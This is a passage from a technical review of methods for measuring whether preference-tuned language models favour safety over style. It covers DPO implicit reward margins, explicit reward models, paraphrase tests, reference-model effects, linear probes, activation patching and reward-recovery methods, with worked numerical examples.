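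Suppose both contexts give "sure" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and one other token 0.1. The overlap s is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the chosen response contains "sure", the coefficient for another response with "sure" in that position is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. For a response with "certainly", it is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Rewarding "sure" therefore lowers the reward for "certainly", although the two mean the same thing. Unlike explicit rewards, the probabilities at each position have to add up to 1, so when one word gains, its most likely alternatives tend to lose.

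### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues also prove a more extreme result. They assume that hidden representations are again fixed, every training response is a single token, the learning rate is small enough, and both kinds of reward model can fit the training pairs perfectly. If the test responses are single tokens that never appeared as responses in training, the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training.

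The proof relies on the last layer, which has one row of weights for each token. The margin between two single-token responses depends only on their two rows, because everything else cancels. Training on other tokens never changes those rows, so the margin between two unseen tokens stays at zero. Razin and colleagues count this tie as half correct.

The explicit reward can do better. After enough training, it correctly ranks every test pair that the widest-margin boundary between chosen and rejected training representations would rank correctly. The number of such pairs depends on how well the representations capture meaning.

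Real responses have many tokens and share most of them with the training data, so the theorem describes a limiting case. It is also about wording in general and includes nothing specific to formatting or refusals.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues trained small models on 80 prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen response was always one of four fixed sentences, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected response was always one of four others, such as "My judgement: never". They then tested the models on paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

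Both kinds of reward ranked the original sentences perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit rewards had an accuracy of 1.0 and the implicit rewards about 0.02. The implicit rewards did much worse than guessing, so training must have pushed the paraphrases' rewards in the wrong direction, as expected if ρ is negative. But the models were trained on the same eight sentences for 50 passes, and ordinary preference datasets are far more varied.

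A more realistic experiment used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses, reusing as little of their wording as possible, and also translated them. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| The same pairs, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
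| The same pairs in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| The same pairs in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| **Average of the reworded sets** | **0.665** | **0.602** |
| Maths from RewardBench | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| Maths from RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| Code from RewardBench | 0.754 | 0.830 |
| **Average of the new subjects** | **0.621** | **0.720** |

Implicit rewards do worse on all the chat pairs but better, on average, on maths and code. This is hard to explain if they are simply poor rewards, but it is consistent with an effect of wording.

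The paraphrase results support that explanation less clearly than they seem to. Paraphrasing lowers accuracy by 6.5 points for explicit rewards and 6.7 for implicit ones, so most of the gap existed before GPT-4.1 paraphrased anything. The implicit reward loses nearly half of its advantage over guessing, and the explicit reward about a quarter. But with the translations included, the explicit reward loses slightly more. Razin and colleagues attribute the original gap to wording too, since new pairs from the same dataset also use new words. They may be right, but this experiment can't separate sensitivity to wording from a general weakness in the implicit reward.

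Training on maths gave a sharper contrast. The explicit and implicit rewards both scored about 0.97 on held-out problems from RewardMATH, but on maths problems from RewardBench, the explicit reward scored 0.988 and the implicit reward only 0.515.

Implicit rewards also had smaller normalised margins than explicit ones: 0.81 against 1.01 on new UltraFeedback pairs, 0.76 against 0.98 on the reworded pairs, and 0.73 against 0.81 on new subjects. Margins are divided by the standard deviation of the reward across all responses in a test set, so rewards that vary a lot from prompt to prompt have smaller normalised margins. Safety margins from implicit and explicit rewards are therefore not comparable.

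Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit rewards do badly because the same model must learn both to write good responses and to recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward was correct on 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward's 98.0%, even though its model never wrote a correct route. This is reassuring for safety margins, which often involve harmful answers that the tuned model would almost never write.

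### How large the gap is with more data

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit and explicit rewards using three models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback. On new pairs from the training dataset, neither was clearly better, and the explicit reward won 52% of comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, it won more than 90%. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

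After training on UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues found gaps of 2.7 and 2.6 points for two Gemma models and none for Mistral 7B. Razin and colleagues found a much larger gap of 11 points on new UltraFeedback pairs. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 pairs, 50 times as many as Razin and colleagues, so their models probably saw a much wider range of wordings. The two studies also used different models and settings, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference.

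Lin and colleagues also tested the smaller Gemma model on safety pairs from RewardBench. After training on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward ranked 68.2% of pairs correctly and the explicit reward 74.1%. The figures were 50.5% and 52.4% for UltraFeedback, and 33.3% and 37.7% for Chatbot Arena. Accuracy differed by 2 to 6 points between the two kinds of reward and by up to about 35 points between datasets. An implicit reward may understate a safety preference somewhat, but by far too little to explain the differences between models trained on different data.

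### Evidence in favour of implicit rewards

The results in *RM-Bench* favour implicit rewards. The paper compares DPO models with explicit reward models trained on the same four datasets. The table gives average accuracy over all subjects and difficulty levels.

| Training data | Implicit, with reference | Explicit | Implicit, reference left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
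| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

With the reference model, the implicit reward wins on every dataset. Without it, the implicit reward loses on every dataset.

The implicit rewards are not consistently more sensitive to style either. Easy accuracy minus hard accuracy gives a simple measure of style's influence. For StackExchange, this difference is 42 points for the implicit reward and 63 for the explicit one. For Chatbot Arena, it is 53 and 72. For Nectar, it is 61 and 16, but the explicit figure is low because that reward favours rich formatting in chat and short, plain text in maths and code, and the two effects partly cancel. On chat prompts alone, the Nectar figures are 75 and 59.

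Conflicts between safety and style vary even more. The next table covers the should-refuse prompts.

| Training data | Implicit, same style | Implicit, hard | Explicit, same style | Explicit, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 95.7 | 98.0 | 90.1 | 88.3 |
| Nectar | 84.5 | 39.4 | 88.2 | 70.0 |
| StackExchange | 76.1 | 49.5 | 49.2 | 16.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 29.8 | 10.1 | 45.5 | 8.3 |

The implicit and explicit rewards give similar results for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the datasets with the most distinctive labeling of refusals. Their results differ by more than 30 points for Nectar and StackExchange. Relative to the explicit rewards, the implicit reward overstates the influence of style for Nectar and understates it for StackExchange.

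But an explicit reward model is a separate network, not a more accurate reading of the DPO model. It learned from the same pairs but may have learned something different from them. The disagreement suggests that the Nectar and StackExchange labels are compatible with several orderings of safety and style. It doesn't establish which kind of reward better describes the DPO model's behaviour.

### What a missing or wrong reference does

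The advantage of implicit rewards in *RM-Bench* depends on having the reference model. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, found that safety scores depend on it especially heavily. Across 14 DPO models, leaving out the reference model lowered accuracy on safety pairs by between 9.8 and 48.7 points, with a drop of 36.5 points for tulu-2-dpo-13b.

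Accuracy on reasoning pairs hardly fell, and for most models it rose. Many of those pairs are code snippets that differ by only a token or two, so the reference model probably gives both versions similar log-probabilities, and subtracting these changes little. Refusals and harmful answers share few tokens, so the subtraction matters much more.

Using the wrong reference model can be just as bad. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar but different base model, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. They also note that some developers, such as those of Mixtral 8x7B and the Qwen chat models, don't document which reference they used, though these models still scored reasonably well.

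Razin and colleagues, by contrast, found the same pattern of results with and without a reference. They seem to have also trained without the reference, so training adjusted the same score they later measured. The models in *RM-Bench* and RewardBench were trained with a reference and tested without one. A safety margin for a DPO model should therefore use the exact reference from its training. If that reference is unknown, a surprising margin is weak evidence about the tuned model.

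### Reconciling the results

On *RM-Bench*, implicit rewards beat explicit ones by 8 to 13 points on chat, but the differences in maths and code range from −3 to +5 points. These scores don't support the explanation that implicit rewards do better on *RM-Bench* because it tests new subjects, although Razin and colleagues did find that implicit rewards do better on new subjects.

The size of the edits may explain more. The chat pairs differ mainly by a planted error, so sensitivity to individual tokens is useful, because one token carries the whole difference in meaning. The same is true of the code pairs from RewardBench, on which Razin and colleagues also found that implicit rewards did better. When two responses use different words throughout, this sensitivity is a weakness. In *RMGAP*, whose responses differ this way in style, Tulu 3 8B's implicit reward picked the most suitable of four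 responses 31.1% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

The paired responses in human preference data also differ throughout. On older test sets of such data, Lambert and colleagues found that tulu-2-dpo-13b scored 49.5% and the explicit reward model Starling-RM-34B scored 71.4%. Starling did not train on those datasets, so prior exposure to them does not explain its lead.

This explanation is still a guess, because none of these studies varied only the size of the edits. Some of the explicit models used for comparison in *RM-Bench* were also weak. The one trained on Nectar ranked only 48.1% of same-style chat pairs correctly, and other explicit models had the highest average scores on the whole benchmark.

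The explanation implies that implicit rewards may be most reliable on style pairs and least reliable on safety pairs, even in a carefully matched comparison, because style pairs usually differ by much smaller edits.

### When a safety margin measures a stock phrase

*TLRS-DPO* (2026) splits the implicit reward into one term per token, so we can see which words produce a margin. In the worked example, the refusal gained 15 units of log-probability, which gave it a reward of 1.5 and a safety margin of 3.5. Suppose 12 of those units came from the opening "I can't help you". If a reworded opening gained only 2 units, the refusal's reward would drop to 0.5 and the margin to 2.5. The harmful answer's penalty also depends on its wording. If a reworded version lost 8 units instead of 20, the margin would shrink further, to 1.3, close to the style margin of 1.0.

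Formatting is also made of tokens. The symbols for headings and bullets are the same in a recipe and in a guide to lock-picking, and they stay in place when someone rewords the text around them. An implicit reward can therefore easily carry a formatting preference over to new topics. The same is true of a preference for stock refusals, which reuse the same phrases, but not of a general preference for harmless over harmful content, because harmful content can be worded in so many ways. We would then expect implicit rewards to overstate safety when the test uses stock refusals and understate it when the safe response is worded unusually. This is a prediction, since Razin and colleagues tested neither refusals nor formatting.

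A low reward for an unusual refusal may also be weak evidence of how the model behaves. Suppose a harmful prompt has only three possible responses, with these invented probabilities and β = 0.1.

| Response | Reference model | Tuned model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Reworded refusal | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.27 |
| Harmful answer | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.18 |

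Tuning has raised the refusal rate from 50% to 92%. But the reworded refusal scores below the harmful answer, because most of the reworded refusal's probability has moved to the stock refusal. A researcher who tested only the reworded refusal would conclude that tuning had made the model less safe.

Treating both refusals as one group fixes this. Their combined probability rose from 0.50 to 0.92, so the reward for refusing, whatever the wording, is 0.1 · log(0.92/0.50) = 0.06, and the margin over the harmful answer is 0.24. Real models have too many possible refusals to list, but researchers can sample responses from both models and count how many refuse. The estimate is unreliable when either model almost never produces one kind of response.

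### A paraphrase check

Rewording the responses and measuring the margin again is a direct test of how much it depends on wording. Razin and colleagues' procedure is a good starting point. They asked GPT-4.1 to keep the meaning and all key information while minimising the overlap in words and phrases. They read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 valid. GPT-5 mini then checked all 400 and flagged 9 as possibly invalid.

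For safety and style, researchers should reword all four responses to each prompt. The rewording should remove stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't help with that" from refusals, but keep the same position and offer of help. It should leave harmful answers exactly as usable as before. Researchers should check this, because a language model may soften these answers or refuse to rewrite them. The rewording should also preserve any formatting and change the length as little as possible. As in the original design, each response needs several wordings.

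The invented results below use the safety and style effects from the four-response design.

| | Original wording | Average over paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Safety effect | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Style effect | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Conflict margin | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Safety outweighs style with the original wording, but after rewording, the safety effect falls by almost two-thirds while the style effect hardly changes, so style outweighs safety. The first column alone would therefore have made a preference for particular phrases look like a preference for safety.

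A reversal like this may mean that tuning taught the model little beyond stock phrases, or that it made the model refuse consistently in those phrases while making all other phrasings less likely, as in the example with three responses. Counting refusals in fresh samples from both models helps distinguish these explanations. Comparison with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs is also useful. If that model ranks the paraphrases correctly, the labels contained a more general distinction that the implicit reward missed.

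### Why closed models are out of reach

Companies that offer a model only through a website or API generally don't let outsiders look up the probability the model assigns to a text they choose. Some APIs report log-probabilities for tokens the model generates, but this doesn't provide the probability of a break-in guide the model would never write.

Measuring a closed model's implicit reward would require the developer to provide the reference model as well as an interface that scores any text. Outsiders could leave out the reference model, as *Reward Auditor* does, but the RewardBench results suggest that this hurts safety scores most. Using an open model as the reference could produce scores no better than guessing. Sampling many responses from a closed model would measure its refusal rate, but not how much of that rate came from preference tuning.

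Developers could compute these margins for their own models, since they have both the tuned model and its reference. Everyone else can use the method only on open-weight models whose reference is known and published, and the models in these experiments are mostly small and several years old. Lambert and colleagues included GPT-4 and Claude 3 models in RewardBench, but they had to prompt them to judge which of two responses was better. A model's stated judgment of two responses can differ from the probabilities it would give them.

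## Do other probes give the same answer?

Computing the implicit reward margin requires probabilities that most companies do not release, and the margin changes with the wording of the test responses. Researchers have therefore studied the preferences of tuned models in other ways. Some read a model's hidden representations directly. Others ask a model to pick the option a particular user would want, or infer from its outputs a reward that would explain them. Several of these methods give results that seem to contradict the margin, mostly because they measure something else.

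### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's hidden representation of it. To build one for harm, researchers run labelled responses through the model and save the representation h from one layer. They leave the model itself unchanged and look for a list of weights w and a number b that make this formula fit the labels:

P(harmless) = σ(w · h + b)

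Suppose representations had only two numbers, and training gave w = (2, −1) and b = 0. The probe would then give a response with h = (1.5, 1) a score of σ(2) = 0.88, and one with h = (0, 1) a score of σ(−1) = 0.27. The calculation is the same for real representations, which have thousands of numbers. The probe's accuracy on new responses measures how easily the property can be read from that layer.

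Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, adapted this to preference pairs. They subtracted the representation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one and trained a probe to distinguish the resulting vector from its negative. This amounts to training only the last layer of an explicit reward model, because the probe's score, w · (h_chosen − h_rejected), serves as the margin in the Bradley-Terry formula. Such a probe shows what a reward model could learn from the representations, which may differ from what the language model already prefers.

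Probe accuracy also doesn't show which answer a model prefers. The Chatbot Arena model in *RM-Bench* usually scores harmful answers above refusals, and a probe might still separate the two perfectly. The sign of a margin would show that the preference is reversed.

### Why readable information may go unused

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains why an accurate probe is weak evidence about behaviour. The probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the property, and later layers may never use the property. A flexible enough probe can also score well by fitting noise. In safety data, the harmless responses are often refusals, so a probe for harm could be detecting phrases like "I can't help" instead.

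*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes two checks. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every word a random label and trains a second probe to predict those labels. If the real probe scores 85% and the control probe 80%, most of the real probe's apparent success could be memorisation, but a control score of 50% makes that much less likely. Amnesic probing, from Elazar and colleagues, removes the directions the probe relies on and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. It compares the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions, since any large enough disturbance can alter an output.

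Models contain information that probes can read but the models don't need. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately decoded properties that were irrelevant to the model's task. Results from Sinha and colleagues suggest the same is true of preferences. They tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with six methods. After DPO, chosen and rejected responses were harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models, but scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench rose slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45 and from 7.35 to 7.39. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, gave the best separation and slightly lower chat scores. The differences in chat scores are tiny, so the safest reading is that they did not follow separability in either direction.

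### Harmlessness beside verbosity

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of six probing tasks for reward models. The tasks cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the last two are the closest to style. For each task, the researchers froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier on its representation of the prompt and response. Each task has an easy version with two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and a hard version that adds a middle label, such as "minorly harmful".

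The table gives the percentage of test responses classified correctly. It includes tulu-2-dpo-13b, the DPO model that put safety above style in most of the *RM-Bench* conflicts.

| Model | Harmlessness, two labels | Complexity, two labels | Verbosity, two labels | Harmlessness, three labels | Complexity, three labels | Verbosity, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | 80.2 | 90.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 61.3 | 66.6 |
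| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 79.8 | 59.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (baseline) | 80.4 | 89.1 | 79.1 | 75.6 | 56.1 | 61.9 |

In all four models, complexity is the easiest property to read with two labels, and harmlessness is the easiest with three. The two halves of the table cover the same models and differ only in how the labels divide the responses, so the order of the accuracies can't be the models' order of priorities.

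The complexity scores may also overstate what the probes found. Five reward models in the benchmark scored exactly 90.9%, which suggests that their probes may have given every response the more common label. If so, a score of 80% on harmlessness could reflect more information than 91% on complexity. The harmlessness labels also come from a different dataset than the other labels.

Huo and colleagues have evidence that their scores are useful. They trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs and used each to tune a language model. On every dimension, probe accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the tuned model's win rate. But the reward models differed mainly in size and amount of training data, and more data could improve probe accuracy and tuning results separately.

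Huo and colleagues also tried to identify which dimensions a reward model relies on when it scores a single response. They grouped the representations of labelled examples into clusters and measured how far a new response was from the centre of each cluster. A response to "How to make a pipe bomb?" tended to be close to the harmlessness clusters, which they took as a sign that the reward relied on harmlessness. When they skipped training samples that were far from every cluster, the tuned model's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while skipping the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. So a large distance from every cluster is a practical warning that a reward may be unreliable. It is more doubtful that the distances identify the reason for a reward, because a response can resemble examples about harm without its harmfulness affecting the score.

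An explicit reward model allows a more direct test. If W is the list of weights in its last layer, moving the representation one unit along a direction u changes the reward by exactly u · W. If u is the direction of a harmlessness probe and the result is close to zero, the reward barely depends on whatever that probe measures. Repeating this with a verbosity probe would give both sensitivities in the same units, but comparing them would still require deciding how large a step is typical in each direction.

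### Which layers produce the preference

Patching changes a model's internal computation and measures the effect, so it can test causes. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair he calculated how strongly a model favours the chosen response y⁺ over the rejected one y⁻:

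Δ log p = log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)

He then ran the base model again, replacing the hidden states of one layer with those the tuned model produced for the same text. If Δ log p goes up, that layer carries part of what tuning changed.

Subtracting the base model's Δ log p from the tuned model's gives exactly the implicit reward margin, with β = 1 and the base model as the reference. Patching can therefore locate the parts of the network that produce a margin, which we can't identify from the margin alone.

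Chaudhury found the largest effects in the middle of the network. A regression predicting the effect from the distance between the two models' activations gave a non-zero weight only to layer 8 of the 16 layers, numbered from 0. The weight was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference at that layer went with a smaller gain in alignment. In a further test, four components of the tuned activations at layer 9 were enough to reproduce the full effect.

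The 80 pairs mix helpfulness with harmlessness, so the result can't separate safety from style. A preference for well-organised answers could produce the same peak as a preference for refusals. Chaudhury also studied only one pair of small models. The comparison starts from the base model, so it includes everything learned since pretraining. Running the procedure separately on safety pairs and style pairs would show whether the two preferences depend on the same layers. If they do, an attempt to weaken one could easily affect the other.

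### Identical answers, different internal states

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared hidden states with visible refusals in Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English. They wrote 124 pairs of nearly identical prompts, only one of which is risky in each pair, across twelve categories of professional risk. In one pair, a nurse asks which dose of a heart drug would be lethal for an elderly patient, and the control asks for the therapeutic dose.

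| Minerva's behaviour | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with both prompts | 59 | 47.6% |
| Refuses both out of caution | 20 | 16.1% |
| Refuses both, the control for lack of information | 23 | 18.5% |
| Refuses only the risky prompt | 22 | 17.7% |

The top two rows total 63.7%, which Davide and Collovà treat as the share of pairs on which the answers show no sensitivity to risk. That figure may be too high. They counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, and the largest category, with 20 pairs, tests whether the model agrees with a false statement. One prompt asks it to confirm that 1 + 3 equals 5. The right reply is a correction, which would apparently count as complying if it contained no refusal phrase.

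To look inside the model, they used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a hidden state in a middle layer into scores for words the model might go on to say. They chose two sets of words for each category, one signalling compliance ("certainly", "here is") and one signalling caution ("confidential", "forbidden"). The latent margin of a prompt is:

m = highest score among compliance words − highest score among caution words

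They averaged m over a range of later layers and subtracted the control prompt's average from the risky prompt's. Suppose the risky prompt has scores of 3.0 for compliance and 4.5 for caution, and the control has 4.0 and 3.5. The margins (compliance minus caution) are −1.5 and 0.5, so the difference is −2.0. A negative difference means the model's internal state leans more toward caution on the risky prompt than on the control.

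Ten of the twelve categories had a negative average, but only two were statistically significant after correcting for twelve tests. Those two were agreeing with false statements (−1.10) and disclosing confidential information (−1.04). The category closest to physical harm averaged −2.52 but contained only four pairs. There is therefore good evidence of a hidden distinction about risk only for confidentiality. Davide and Collovà also didn't test whether the pairs with identical answers are the ones with clear internal differences.

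Latent margins and reward margins could easily give different results for the same model. Comparing latent margins across two prompts shows whether the model's internal state responds to risk, while a reward margin compares two responses to one prompt. Minerva's internal state might respond to the risk in a request even though the model still favours the answer over the refusal. A refusal rate or reward margin alone would make this look like a failure to detect the risk.

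### A probe that reads but does not steer

Minerva is also a clear example of a model not using information it has, this time about facts. Davide and Collovà put 25 falsehoods into prompts in five ways. The model repeated a falsehood most often when the prompt took it for granted, as in a question about the population of London, the capital of France. It repeated 18 of the 25 falsehoods in that case, compared with one to four when the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth.

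For 25 of the 29 wrong answers, the lens ranked the correct word among its top ten. The researchers then removed the direction belonging to the false word from the model's hidden states while it generated a new answer. This corrected 11 of the 25 answers, and removing a random direction corrected none, according to two judges who didn't know which treatment had produced which text.

Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe on 640 other prompts to detect whether a premise was true. It was 77% accurate at layer 10. Removing the probe's direction restored the correct word in none of the 25 answers and changed only three outputs. They conclude that information a probe can detect does not necessarily control what the model writes.

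The conclusion is plausible, but this test is weaker than it sounds. It removed the direction only in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was about 61%, and left the earlier layers unchanged. Removing the direction at layer 10, where the probe worked best, might have had a larger effect. Also, a single direction seldom holds all the information about a property, which is why amnesic probing repeats the removal until no probe can detect the property. A harm probe needs a test of this kind before anyone treats its accuracy as evidence that a model prioritizes safety.

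### Guessing what a user cares about

Choice tests need only a model's answers, so they work on closed models. The *Deep Value Benchmark* starts with a user's past choices, in which a value always came with a particular surface trait. It then separates the two and records which one a model follows. Ashkinaze and colleagues took the values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and a psychological theory of basic human values. The surface traits include formal or casual forms of address. In one scenario, a user chooses between two AI tools for reviewing contracts. One avoids harming the people involved and adapts to its users, while the other corrects its past errors and works the same way for everyone.

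On average, the models followed the deeper value 30% of the time. This fell to 25% when they had to reason step by step, possibly because their written reasoning often mentioned the surface traits. It rose only to 33% when the researchers told them to follow the deeper value. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. The rate also varied by value, from 51% for tradition to well below the average for keeping promises, with universalism at 42%.

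Ashkinaze and colleagues raise an important objection themselves, which is that following the value isn't always the reasonable choice. Values are harder to see than surface traits, and they don't guide every decision. The design makes the objection stronger. If a user has picked the formal, harm-avoiding option forty times, the choices fit a liking for formality exactly as well as a concern about harm. By Bayes' rule, evidence that two explanations predict equally well leaves their odds unchanged:

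P(value | choices) / P(trait | choices) = P(value) / P(trait)

The result thus reflects what a model assumed about users before it saw any examples. This also explains why more examples made almost no difference. The rate was 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with either 20 or 40.

The 33% result partly addresses the objection, since telling the models to follow the value removes the ambiguity about the goal. But the models still had to work out which value the choices shared. When the researchers named the values behind the options, the models matched them accurately, so the difficulty seems to be inferring the value. Human performance on the same task is unknown. Participants in a validation study predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them the user's value beforehand.

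A model that firmly prefers safety could therefore still score low. It could refuse every dangerous request and still guess that this user likes formal language. The test measures how a model infers someone else's priorities, which a reward margin doesn't measure. That inference matters for assistants that act on a user's behalf, but the test doesn't rank the model's own preferences.

### When the user's values are known

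In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) described the user to the model, so it mostly did not have to guess the user's preferences. Their 288 user profiles combined answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs about subjects such as religion, authority and national pride, with preferences for verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. They asked six models to choose the response the user would prefer. Four were general language models acting as judges, and two were explicit reward models from the Skywork series.

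In the conflict pairs, one response matched the user's values but in a style the user disliked, and the other was in the preferred style but fit the values less well. The instructions didn't specify whether values or style mattered more. Models chose the response in the preferred style more often, by 32.8 percentage points on average, or about 66% to 34%. The gap was widest for a Skywork model built on Qwen 3, at 46.6 points.

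The models may have favored style because the style preferences were easier to find. A full profile has about 200 statements about values and only four about style. Ghate and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the models four of each, with at least one relevant value statement, and the models still favored style. Finding the relevant statement is clearly difficult, though. With full profiles, the best accuracy over all kinds of pairs was below 75%, compared with more than 99% when the model saw only the relevant preferences. The second figure is high partly because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under those conditions.

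Without a profile, the models mostly preferred long, formal and difficult text, although Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise answers. These built-in preferences can't fully explain the conflict results, because the profiles specified every combination of styles equally often.

The values in this benchmark don't separate safe responses from harmful ones. Whether a response treats religion as important, for example, has no obvious bearing on harm, and a user may well mind a tiresome style more than a mild disagreement. Some of the responses that count as a poor match are only neutral. The result is more like the chat comparisons in *RM-Bench*, which set a small difference in content against an obvious difference in style, than a choice between a refusal and a guide to a crime.

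### Working backwards from outputs to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make observed behaviour a good choice. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues applied it to small language models in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024). They tuned two Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover the classifier's judgements from the models' outputs alone.

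For each prompt, they took a non-toxic output o⁺ from the tuned model and a toxic output o⁻ from the untuned model. They fitted a reward R̂, a weighted sum of the values in a text's hidden representation, by training it on the difference x = R̂(o⁺) − R̂(o⁻). The loss is −x when the non-toxic output scores higher and −2x when the toxic one does, so a wrong ranking raises the loss twice as much as a correct ranking by the same margin lowers it. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

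Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so high accuracy doesn't mean the method found the original reward. Suppose a reward has one weight for safety and one for formatting, and every output of the tuned model is both safer and better formatted than the untuned model's. The table shows the margins that three different rewards would produce.

| Weights (safety, formatting) | Safe and formatted against unsafe and plain | Safe and plain against unsafe and formatted |
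|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |

All three explain the observed outputs equally well, and only the conflict pair in the last column distinguishes them. Outputs rarely include such pairs because the model can format its refusals, which is also why refusal rates miss these conflicts. The order of safety and style in the reward therefore can't be determined from the outputs. The implicit reward avoids this problem because researchers can compute it for any text.

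### Measuring how much remains open

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, deal with the ambiguity by estimating a whole range of plausible rewards. They begin with a broad distribution over the weights θ, which they narrow with pairs of outputs from a tuned and an untuned model. The probability of each pair follows the Bradley-Terry formula, where φ(o) is a numerical representation of an output and α is a fixed scale:

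P(o⁺ beats o⁻) = σ(α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])

They add the data in five rounds, starting each round from the distribution the previous one produced. If the distribution keeps shrinking, they take this as evidence that the data are ruling out alternative rewards.

With Llama-3.2-1B, the method recovered a reward that clearly separated toxic from non-toxic text, and training a fresh model on it reduced toxic output about as much as the original classifier did. This depended on having enough data. After only one round, the recovered reward led the new model to produce repetitive fragments that avoided toxic words because they had almost no content. On a separate helpfulness dataset, the recovered reward ranked about 73% of pairs correctly.

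However, a shrinking distribution can be misleading when we compare safety with style. In the example with two weights, the data determine only their sum. Suppose both weights start with a variance of 1, so that their sum and their difference each have a variance of 2. Enough pairs might reduce the variance of the sum to 0.11 while the variance of the difference stays at 2. The distribution as a whole would be much smaller, but we still wouldn't know which weight is larger.

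The approximation that Bou and colleagues use could hide this because it treats the weights as independent to keep the calculation manageable. In this example, it would give each weight a variance of 0.1, and so their difference a variance of 0.2, which is a tenth of the true value. The researchers tested toxicity and helpfulness separately, so this problem may not have affected their results. An audit of relative priority would need conflict pairs in the data and should report the uncertainty in the difference between the weights.

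### Whether the methods measure the same thing

| Method | What it measures | Access it needs | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward margin | How tuning changed the preference between two texts | Probabilities from the tuned and reference models | Safety against style, mostly as accuracies |
| Linear probe | Whether hidden states contain a readable distinction | Hidden states | Harmlessness and style separately |
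| Patching | Which layers produce a change in preference | Hidden states of two models | Helpfulness and harmlessness mixed |
| Choice test | What a model predicts a user will choose | Answers only | Values against style |
| Reward recovery | Which rewards could explain the outputs | Outputs from before and after tuning | Toxicity and helpfulness separately |

Only the implicit reward has been used to compare safety with style directly, so the other methods can't yet confirm or contradict its results. In Tulu-2-dpo-13b, the implicit reward usually favours the refusal when safety and style conflict. Probe accuracies add little on this point, because whether they are higher for harmlessness or verbosity depends on the number of labels.

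The probes agree most clearly about style. In *EVALUESTEER* and the chat comparisons of *RM-Bench*, models often follow style when the competing difference in content is small. In *RM-Bench*, models preferred the safe option much more often when choosing between a refusal and a harmful answer. This may be because larger content differences outweigh style, but no study has varied the size of the content difference while keeping the style difference fixed.

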